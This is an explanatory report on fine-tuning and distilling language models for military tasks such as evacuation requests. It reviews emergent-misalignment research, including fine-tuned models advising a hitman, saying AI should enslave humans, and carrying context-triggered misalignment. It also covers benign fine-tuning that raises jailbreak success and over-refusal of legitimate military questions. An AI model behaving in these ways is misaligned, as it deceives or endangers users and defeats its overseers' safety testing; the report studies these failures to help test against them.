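The usual remedy is replay, mixing general examples into the new training data so that training continues to reinforce the old abilities. Park and colleagues added about 10 million tokens of ordinary web text to the doctrine corpus. They used far more general data in supervised fine-tuning, starting with 939,000 general examples alongside the 255,000 military ones, then cutting the general examples to 100,000 for a final pass. Most of the data in the preference stage were general, so they added the 19,000 military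 pairs to protect what the model had just learned about defense.

| Stage | General average without replay | With replay | Military multiple choice without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 61.7 | 63.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| Preference optimization | 64.7 | 64.7 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

Replay made the biggest difference in supervised fine-tuning, where it improved the military score and left the general average 5.7 points higher than without replay. Some of that difference probably reflects new learning rather than prevented forgetting. The base model had never been trained to follow instructions, the general examples taught it to, and the general average at this stage includes an instruction-following test.

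After preference training, Salute-LLM scores about half a point lower than the base model on the five tests that both took. The published average appears to show a full recovery, rising from 64.0 for the base model to 64.7 for Salute-LLM, but the base model's figure leaves out the instruction-following test. The loss is small compared with the gain of 14 points on military questions.

The evacuation model needs to understand garbled speech and follow instructions about a form, but it doesn't need graduate-level physics. Salute-LLM followed every instruction in 71% of the prompts on the instruction-following test, compared with 76% for the developer's tuned version. A team building a model for a bounded task can choose replay examples to preserve the abilities the task requires and accept losses elsewhere.

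Skipping replay to narrow the model through forgetting would be a mistake, because a model that has forgotten some chemistry will usually still answer chemistry questions, but less accurately.

### EdgeRunner 20B and the claim of parity

EdgeRunner AI, a US company that sells language models for devices without a network connection, made a stronger claim. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), who all worked for the company, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and announced "military task parity with GPT-5" in *EdgeRunner 20B*.

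The researchers used language models to turn military documents and websites into 1.6 million question-answer records. One model summarized each document, another wrote questions and answers about its passages, and a third accepted, corrected or discarded each pair. The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5 on four military test sets, at three settings for how much the models reason before answering.

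The table gives each outcome for EdgeRunner and its p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. FitzGerald and colleagues named a winner when the p-value was below 0.05 and otherwise called the result a tie.

| Test set | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mostly infantry | 180 | Tie (0.752) | Tie (0.102) | Win (0.023) |
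| Combat medic | 446 | Tie (0.574) | Tie (0.082) | Loss (0.002) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie (0.512) | Tie (0.420) | Tie (0.805) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss (0.002) | Win (0.003) | Win (0.005) |

This makes three wins, two losses and seven ties. The claim of parity depends on counting the ties as evidence that the models are equal, but a tie only means the test didn't find a clear difference. All seven ties are on the three small sets, while every comparison on the set with 5,000 questions showed a clear difference.

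On the combat medic set at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner's model made 32% more errors than GPT-5, yet the result counts as a tie. If the p-value of 0.082 comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the data are consistent with anything from about 4% fewer errors to 68% more. On the cyber set at the same setting, the range is roughly 56% fewer to 135% more. FitzGerald and colleagues ran the small sets two or three times with different random seeds, which reduces random variation in the answers but adds no new questions.

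To show parity, they would have had to choose a margin before the test, such as 10% more errors, and then show that the whole plausible range stayed within it. This would have taken many more questions.

Another problem is that, with twelve comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, two equally good models would have a fair chance of showing a significant difference in at least one. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.004 here. At that threshold, one win and two losses remain significant. One of the losses is on the combat medic set at high reasoning, where EdgeRunner's model made about 69% more errors than GPT-5. That set is the closest of the four to the evacuation task.

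The grading may also favor EdgeRunner's model. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partially correct or incorrect. For three of the four sets, the reference answers came from the same pipeline as the training data, and Army officers then checked them. A model trained on answers from that pipeline may match the references in wording and emphasis as well as in substance. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set without AI help, but it has only 142 questions, and all three of its comparisons are ties.

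FitzGerald and colleagues removed test questions that matched or nearly matched training questions. This would leave in differently worded questions about the same paragraph. Holding out whole passages from training, as the SALUTE team did, is a stronger precaution.

They also withheld the absolute scores, so readers can't tell how good either model is. If GPT-5 answered 95% of the medic questions correctly, EdgeRunner's model, with 32% more errors, would have answered 93.4% correctly. If GPT-5 got 60%, EdgeRunner's model would have got 47.2%. The company keeps the test sets hidden for national security reasons but offers US service members and civil servants an audit of the data and methods. A buyer should accept the offer and also run a test that the company did not write.

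The model beat GPT-5 at two of the three settings on the largest set, and it can run on a laptop, so it may well be the better choice for a unit with no connection to a data center. But the results don't show that it matches GPT-5 on military tasks in general, and GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, was no longer one by late 2026.

The experiments also give evidence about forgetting. FitzGerald and colleagues compared their model with the original gpt-oss-20b on six general tests at three reasoning settings and found one statistically significant loss, in mathematics at the low setting. The other 17 comparisons were ties and should be read with the same caution as the ties with GPT-5.

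Across more than 40 training runs, the best results came from a learning rate of one millionth or lower. Three of the reported runs differ only in this setting. On combat arms questions, the model trained at one millionth made 35% more errors than the finished model, the one trained at five times that rate made 163% more, and the one trained at ten times that rate made 515% more. Changing the weights too much at each step can therefore severely worsen a model's performance on the subject it is being trained on.

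### Earlier models and their successors

The Army's TRACLM models from 2024 went through many of the same steps. The first version was trained only with continued pretraining and could not reliably follow instructions. For the second, Ruiz and Sell added 52,000 general question-answer pairs, but the model had trouble with follow-up questions. For the third, they trained the model on about 500,000 Army pairs and 300,000 general ones.

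The three versions of TRACLM got 31%, 58% and 70% right on 577 questions from real Army courses and exams. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a newer general model with no Army tuning, got 73%. The gap between the last two scores could be due to chance, and TRACLM did better on several of the other Army tests. Still, after months of specialized work, it had no clear advantage on the exam questions over a model anyone could download. A team should test a current general model with the list of codes in its prompt before fine-tuning one for the evacuation task.

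The third TRACLM model also sometimes generated answers naming OpenAI as its creator. The general question-answer pairs used as replay data contained such statements, which nobody had removed, so replay data need to be checked as carefully as military data.

Scale AI fine-tuned Defense Llama, its 2024 adaptation of Llama 3, partly to reduce refusals. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, the company's head of federal delivery, Dan Tadross, said that general models still refused some questions about war planning, even on the military's classified networks. He gave the example of an officer in an exercise who gets advice from a model to seek a diplomatic solution. The company used supervised fine-tuning on doctrine, humanitarian law and policy, and reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust the model's tone.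 Fine-tuning therefore specialized the model for defense but widened rather than narrowed the range of requests it would answer. A later product page, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, offers "custom LLMs for defense" that are still based on Llama 3.

On August 18, 2026, EdgeRunner AI and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced a newer model, EdgeRunner-Camo, which they fine-tuned partly on data from CamoGPT, the center's own chatbot. They claim it makes up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army benchmarks, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The 37% figure is the best of the six results, and the partners created the benchmarks themselves.

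商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes training data drawn from 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations. The developers filtered out non-military questions, personal information and questions that needed outside tools or a document search. Real conversations are probably closer to what soldiers ask than questions that a model writes from a manual. But removing non-military questions means only that the model isn't trained on them at this stage, and doesn't teach it to decline them.

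### Better answers, but no boundary

Fine-tuning only shifts probabilities, so it can't forbid an output. If it reduced the chance of a wrong N in line 6 from 64% to 0.5%, an excellent result, 10,000 such reports would still produce about 50 requests that wrongly indicate to the crew that there are no enemy troops. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because training can't guarantee that a wrong N never gets the highest score on a new message.

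The effect on out-of-scope requests is even less certain. Suppose someone asks the fine-tuned evacuation model how much ammunition Dagger Two has left. If the training data contain only casualty reports, no example directly rewards or penalizes any answer to this question. The model might decline, guess a number or produce an evacuation request for casualties who don't exist. Developers can add examples of declining, but that is a separate method with its own failures. Fine-tuning can also cause behavioral drift, meaning unintended changes outside the trained task.

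Salute-LLM kept much of its general ability after military training. It still solved 86% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, about the same as before. The developers intended this, and replay was partly responsible. An operator who wants a model that only discusses doctrine would need another way to stop it from doing arithmetic.

The published tests would not reveal whether a model stays within its boundary. SALUTE, EdgeRunner 20B and TRACLM all measure whether a model answers military questions well, but none reports how often the model declines requests outside its subject. By design, every military question in SALUTE's data also has an answer in its source passage, so those examples do not train the model to recognize missing information.

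A team that fine-tunes a model for evacuation requests should therefore include many incomplete reports in the training data, with "not stated" and "unknown" in the correct places. After every training run, the team should remeasure the valid-but-wrong rate and how often the model refuses out-of-scope requests.

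## Unintended changes in behavior after fine-tuning on combat and targeting data

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to questions outside the training examples, because the loss covers only those examples. A team that tests only the trained task won't notice these changes. For example, training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have studied this kind of drift, which they call emergent misalignment, closely since early 2025.

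### The insecure-code experiments

The effect first appeared in a February 2025 preprint, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues expanded for *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user was not warned about. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as intended.

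Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and incoherent answers were left out. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband and said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

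Three control groups help to narrow down the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Conduct on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | About 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model obeys harmful requests |

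Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, because an assistant that hands over flawed code without a warning looks malicious. Training on the same code had little effect when the user in the examples had asked for it, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. The insecure-code models also usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the change.

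The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked its eight questions because they produced interesting answers, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave about 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with their own 240 prompts, but of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more in one run.

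*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, a benchmark called EMERGE. It covers eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and measures eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. On the benchmark's scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.306, while the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.079 and 0.001.

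This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that new models are immune. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the low-rank updates changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may explain why its behavior changed so little. A full update, like the one Park and colleagues used for Salute-LLM, could have a larger effect.

A model's size doesn't reliably predict its safety either, so a team has to test the model it intends to use. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in open models with more than 200 billion weights, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among models of 4 to 70 billion weights.

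### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

Suppose every training example gives bad advice about car repairs. The rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about cars, and good advice otherwise" fit these examples equally well, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. The model learns whichever rule is easier to reach from its existing weights.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an answer in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into a large number of simpler patterns, or features, many of which people can interpret. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the ones that had increased most.

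The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on text by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The researchers argue that the model learned to represent these characters in pre-training. Strengthening one of them makes the bad car advice more probable, which lowers the loss, but also brings out the character's other behavior.

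Later work supports this account. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes the opposite change, where training on bad advice weakens features linked to a helpful assistant. Strengthening the feature that had weakened most brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

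There is also more direct evidence that the broad change is easier to learn. Wang and colleagues produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each of its answers and never saw an example of a bad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier measurements in which the general solution was more efficient and stable than the narrow one. They looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training, and found none. But they tried this on only one model and one dataset, so a narrower solution may still exist.

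The persona account may not be the whole explanation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, and its results were sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Any experiment on combat data would therefore have to use good and bad examples of matching length.

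### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers usually train a general model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. Further fine-tuning can weaken this training, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which ordinary fine-tuning increased harmful response rates by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

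Some fine-tuning data can cause a far larger increase. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This is a worst case, because the researchers filtered the recordings by proximity instead of sampling them at random.

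Fine-tuning on military data may degrade a model's safety even when the data is harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that the model represented internally in much the same way as harmful ones, and found that training on them degraded safety. Casualty reports may have the same effect because, although harmless, they are full of wounds, weapons and enemy positions.

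The format of the answers could also affect whether a model refuses. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes research finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response and a small share of the weights. If every response in an evacuation model's fine-tuning data begins with line 1 of the form, the model sees no examples that begin with a refusal.

Other results are more reassuring. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. The nearest military evidence comes from EdgeRunner AI's *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which used 221 realistic questions that Army veterans chose because a model might treat them as unsafe. The original gpt-oss-20b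 refused 97.0% of them, and the company's military version, EdgeRunner 20B, refused 96.7%.

Military fine-tuning barely changed the model's refusals, perhaps because the company used a very low learning rate. The questions were legitimate, however, and the company regards refusing them as a defect. The comparison also doesn't measure emergent misalignment, which can leave refusals unchanged.

### Two hypotheses about combat data

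No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on combat or targeting data and then compared its behavior on unrelated subjects with the original's, so any prediction of the effect is an extrapolation from other kinds of data. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defense ministry could produce a deceptive model by training it to refuse less, but their experiments used code and medical advice.

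One hypothesis is that lawful data based on doctrine teach restraint, because doctrine covers when not to attack as well as how to attack. For example, one of the four types of doctrine question in the SALUTE data deals with conditions, constraints, exceptions and decision criteria. The insecure-code controls also give the hypothesis some support, since training on the same code had little effect when the request gave a legitimate reason for it. Like code written for a legitimate reason, a staff officer's lawful recommendation, with reasons, doesn't look like an assistant betraying its user.

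The other hypothesis is that one-sided data about attack shift the model's dispositions. A unit might compile a dataset from past strikes, with a description of a site as each input and a recommendation to attack as each output. If nobody recorded the cases where the staff decided against a strike, "recommend an attack" fits the data as well as "recommend an attack if the law permits it", as in the car-repair problem. Learning the simpler rule might also make the model more aggressive in general, though nobody has shown this.

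Correct answers may not always be safe to train on, which would leave the first hypothesis with less support. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the top-rated ones caused some.

Stating a legitimate purpose in the training data doesn't fully prevent misalignment either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the version of the insecure-code data in which users ask for flawed code for teaching. The model gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. For a military model, prompts that resemble the training data matter most.

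Fine-tuning on doctrine that explains its reasoning seems less risky than fine-tuning on records of attacks alone. The clearest cases of emergent misalignment involve training on answers that are wrong or harm the user, and lawful targeting advice is neither wrong nor harmful to the user. But this is a judgment about an untested case, and it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

An experiment could separate the hypotheses by varying two properties of the data independently. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one model on four sets of fictional scenarios, with the same number of examples and similar lengths:

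| | No reasons given | Legal and doctrinal reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| **Every decision is to attack** | Set A | Set B |
| **Half the decisions are to hold fire** | Set C | Set D |

A fifth copy, trained on supply reports, would show the effect of military fine-tuning in general. If one-sided data shift a model's dispositions, the copies trained on A and B should give more harmful answers on unrelated subjects than those trained on C and D. If training on doctrine makes models more restrained, B and D should do better than the original model on new law-of-war problems. Both hypotheses could be true. The researchers would need several training runs for each dataset, because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in only one of two runs.

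### ARMOR 2025 and the law of war

Some of the tests needed to measure such changes already exist. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) presents a test that covers the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. The test has 519 multiple-choice questions with three options each, in 12 categories such as proportionality, treatment of detainees and accurate reporting.

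To build it, they extracted individual rules from the official texts and had Claude, GPT and Gemini models turn each rule into a question. They gave the models the exact wording of each rule to reduce reliance on what the models had learned in training. They then removed near-duplicates and checked by hand that the source supported the correct answer to each question.

Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Models did worst on questions about moral reasoning and detainees. Refusals were rare, at most 9 of 519 questions (1.7%). Several of the models were already old, and Johns and colleagues tested them only as their developers released them, so the results don't show what fine-tuning does.

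A team could use the same questions before and after its own fine-tuning and count how many answers change in each direction. Suppose 20 correct answers become wrong and 8 wrong answers become correct, a net loss of 2.3 percentage points. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.6% of the time, so the loss is probably real. Single categories are much harder to judge because they have only about 43 questions on average, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

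Multiple-choice questions have deeper limits as a test of conduct:

- The lawful answer is always on the page. A model that picks it out of three options might not raise the issue by itself when an officer asks for a quick recommendation.
- Some questions are easy to guess. In two of the three examples that Johns and colleagues print, the correct option is the long, qualified one, and the others are absolute.
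- The team reviewed the questions to avoid violence, so that models wouldn't refuse because of trigger words. Drift that appears only in response to vivid combat language could therefore go undetected.
- A model can know a rule and still give advice that breaks it. Answering A, B or C tests the knowledge.

Johns and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out deception, contested communications and long-term planning. They still propose it as a gatekeeping test for defense purchases. It could reasonably rule out a model that does badly, but a high score should not be enough to approve one.

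### Remedies and what they cost

**Mixing in general data.** Developers mix general data into fine-tuning to reduce forgetting (replay), which also dilutes bad examples. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the data was insecure. They also corrected a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned.

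These fixes may work less well than standard tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when they added an instruction to the questions to format answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't fully remove the problem.

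The same pattern appeared with recipes. One dataset had poisonous ingredients in all the fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, and in no others. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this dataset did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. It never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip. Mixing is still worthwhile because it reduces the overall harm. But a team that mixes 20% bad targeting examples into good general data might get a model that misbehaves only when the subject is targeting.

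The simplest ways to keep a model's weights near the original are to stop training early or to lower the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last one without detectable misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. For GPT-4o, where they had no access to intermediate copies, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

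Results with other data and models are less favorable. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of the task on average, and they could never avoid it while keeping 90% of the performance. They think this is because the training data are so similar in subject to the questions about harm. Combat data are also similar to those questions, so stopping early may work poorly for them. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is a solution even for code, because their Qwen model was still improving at the task after misalignment became detectable.

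Developers can also add a penalty to the loss, for example

$$L' = L + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2$$

where $W$ stands for the original weights, $W'$ for the new ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\lambda$ protects the old behavior but makes the new task harder to learn. Domingues and colleagues report that constraints of this general kind reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it.

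In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training is less likely to change the model's default behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

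Some prompts can still trigger the behavior, however. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and that "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues could trigger it even with instructions that meant the opposite of the original one. The method also requires developers to know in advance what might go wrong and to find an instruction that produces it. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many of the instructions failed to produce the unwanted behavior, possibly because the original model refused to follow them.

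**Screening the data.** Removing bad examples avoids hidden triggers, provided that someone can find those examples. Automatic toxicity filters are poorly suited to this job because they may flag a lawful description of an attack and pass a calm recommendation that ignores civilians nearby. Reviewers need to know the subject, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. At two minutes per example, one expert would need 200 hours to review 6,000 examples. Careful reading still can't catch everything. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through number sequences that look harmless.

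Developers can supplement screening by examining the trained model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues saw activity in the toxic-persona feature increase when only 5% of the data were bad, while their ordinary test still showed no misalignment. Checking for such increases could give an early warning, but it requires access to that internal activity and a trained sparse autoencoder.

If fine-tuning has already made a model misaligned, developers can try to correct its internal activity while it runs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned responses from zero to 40.7%. Two methods of steering the model toward honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. Both are still far too high for military use, so retraining on better data would be safer.

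### A before-and-after test

EMERGE offers a good starting point for a test procedure, and the work on conditional misalignment suggests an important addition. A team that fine-tunes a model on combat data could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, keep a copy of the original model, choose the tests and set the largest acceptable change for each.
2. Fine-tune a control model on data with the same format and length but routine content, such as supply reports. Train both the combat model and the control at least three times with different random seeds.
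3. Give all the models several hundred open questions about unrelated subjects, and sample about ten answers to each. EMERGE has roughly 400 questions for each behavior.
4. Repeat the questions with cues from the training data, such as call signs, grid references, the usual report format and the word "target".
5. Test the law of war with ARMOR 2025, and then with open scenarios in which nobody mentions the law and the model has to raise the problem itself.
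6. Measure refusals of both dangerous requests and legitimate military ones.
7. Run general ability tests. Domingues and colleagues flag a result if ability falls by more than 5 points while misalignment rises, because some of the bad answers may then come from incompetence.
8. Have two judge models from different developers score the answers, and have people read a sample, including some that the judges passed.

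To compare behaviors that start from different levels, Domingues and colleagues divide each increase by the room there was for it:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

An increase from 2% to 6% gives 0.04, and an increase from 60% to 80% gives 0.5. A team should look at the original rates as well, because a rise from 2% to 6% triples the number of harmful answers.

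The test should also include the tasks the model will be used for. If a unit wants its combat-tuned model to draft evacuation requests, testers can write pairs of radio reports that are identical except that the patient is an American soldier in one and an enemy prisoner in the other. The model's two requests should differ only in line 8, with A for the soldier and E for the prisoner. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment, so a lower precedence for the prisoner in line 3 would be a serious error. If such differences become more common after fine-tuning, and the control model doesn't show the same increase, the combat data are the likely cause.

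## Distilling a general model into a small single-purpose one

A fine-tuned general-purpose model can still write anything it could write before. Distillation instead trains a separate model, the student, to do one task using the outputs of a larger model, the teacher. The student may be small enough to run on a laptop with no network connection, and for some tasks engineers can build it so that it cannot write free text.

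Distillation also saves a lot of human labor. If a unit has 20,000 recorded casualty reports but no matching evacuation requests, the teacher could write the requests, and medics would only need to write the answers for the test set. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

### What the student copies

The student can copy the teacher's probabilities, its written answers or its reasoning.

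*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, describes the standard way to copy probabilities. For each example, both models give a probability to every possible answer. The engineers calculate these at a temperature $T$ above 1, which flattens the probabilities so that the small ones count for more. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\bigl[-\log q_c(1)\bigr] + \alpha T^2\Bigl[-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\Bigr]$$

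where $p_i(T)$ is the teacher's probability for answer $i$ at temperature $T$, $q_i(T)$ is the student's, and $c$ is the correct answer. The first part is the ordinary supervised loss, and the second measures how closely the student matches the teacher. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Flattening weakens the second part's effect on the weights by a factor of about $T^2$, so the formula multiplies it by $T^2$ to compensate.

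Suppose line 6 had only three possible codes, and the teacher gives P 95%, N 4% and E 1%. At a temperature of 3, these become 64%, 22% and 14%, as in an example in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015). Now compare two students:

| | P | N | E | Loss from the correct answer alone | Extra loss from not matching the teacher, $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.05 | 0 |
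| Student B | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Both students give the correct answer, P, a probability of 95%, so the supervised loss can't distinguish them. The teacher's probabilities can, because student B ranks the two wrong codes in the opposite order from the teacher. Student B's extra loss would be only 0.04 at a temperature of 1, so the higher temperature gives this difference about eight times as much weight. But neither the supervised loss nor the teacher's probabilities reflect which mistake would endanger a helicopter crew.

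Training a student to copy the teacher's probabilities requires access to the teacher's scores, which are available with an open model but not through a chat window. If the student writes text, the two models must also share a vocabulary or have a way to translate between their vocabularies.

Training on written answers works with any teacher that returns text. The teacher writes a request for each report, and the student learns from these pairs through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The SALUTE team similarly used a larger Qwen model to write its question-answer pairs. Each example contains less information than the teacher's probabilities would, because it includes only the answer P and not the 4% probability the teacher assigned to N. Engineers can recover some of that information by sampling the teacher repeatedly, since about 4 in 100 answers would then be N.

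*Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) lists reasoning patterns among the things a teacher can pass on. To pass them on, the teacher writes out its steps before the answer, for example that the patrol took fire an hour ago and it has been quiet since, so enemy troops may still be near. The student learns to write similar steps and then the code. This may help when several facts affect one line, but it makes the student slower and gives testers more text to check. The steps may have little to do with how the student arrived at the code, so a reviewer shouldn't treat them as proof.

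### Free text or a fixed set of labels

A small student model that writes free text has too many possible outputs to list, just as a large model does. Engineers can stop it from writing free text by replacing its last layer, which scores each of perhaps 50,000 tokens, with one that scores only a fixed set of labels. For line 6, the labels would be N, P, E, X, "not stated" and "unknown". The software picks the label with the highest score, so no input can produce any other output. The student also needs an "out of scope" label, because otherwise a question about ammunition would still get one of those six answers.

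Grid references and radio frequencies have too many values for this, but the student can label the transcript instead. It marks each token as the start of a grid reference, the inside of one, or neither, and ordinary code copies the marked tokens onto the form. A message of 40 tokens contains 820 unbroken sequences of tokens, so line 1 has at most 820 possible values for that message instead of 100 million. The student can't invent a grid reference, although it can pick the wrong one if the speaker mentions two.

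A label-only student is less flexible than a general model. It can't produce an explanation of its choice or a question for the medic. If the Joint Trauma System added a code to line 6, the team would have to add a label and retrain the student, whereas a general model might need only a new sentence in its prompt.

### What formal verification can prove

Testing a student on 3,000 messages shows how it handles those messages and, statistically, others like them. Formal verification is meant to give a stronger guarantee. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines it as a mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, and the proof is complete if it can show that none exists.

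Formal verification works well for some small networks. One standard test, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has about 13,000 weights, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and outputs one of five advisories. Engineers can write down a range for each number and the advisories that would be acceptable within those ranges, and a verifier can check all of the infinitely many situations they cover at once.

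Language is harder because someone first has to define "correct" mathematically, and nobody has a formula for every phrase that suggests enemy troops may be near. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that anyone who could write such a definition for a typical neural-network task probably wouldn't need the network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes safeNLP, the contest's most relevant benchmark, which shows how researchers get around the problem. It has two networks of about 4,000 weights each, and a separate language model converts every sentence into 30 numbers before it reaches the network. The benchmark's creators reworded each sentence in many ways, converted all the versions and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier has to prove that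 the network gives every point in the box the right label.

A team could do this for a small line 6 classifier and prove that it doesn't assign N to any point in a box around "we're taking fire". But the proof would cover only the steps after the text is converted to numbers, and it wouldn't cover a new phrasing that falls outside the box.

Proofs about larger language models are much more limited:

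- Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, examined three classifiers for toxic text, the largest with 8 billion weights, by checking only the last step of the calculation. That step is a weighted sum, so they could calculate the lowest possible score in a box directly, as $z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b$, where $w_i$ is the weight on internal number $i$, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of its range, and $b$ is a constant. Every set of boxes contained a point that the classifier would wrongly pass as harmless. The researchers couldn't convert these points back into text, so there may be no real message that produces them.
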